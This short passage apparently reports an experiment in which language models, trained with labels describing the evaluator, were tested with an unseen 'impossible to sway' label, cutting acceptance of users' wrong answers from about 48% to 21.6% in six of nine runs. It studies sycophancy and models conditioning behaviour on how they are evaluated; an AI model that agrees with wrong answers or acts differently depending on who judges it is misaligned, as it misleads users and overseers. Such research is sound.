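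After training, the researchers labeled the evaluator as impossible to sway, a label that appeared in no training example. The models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Results varied by training run, with six of the nine models learning to use the label and the other three agreeing with users much as before.
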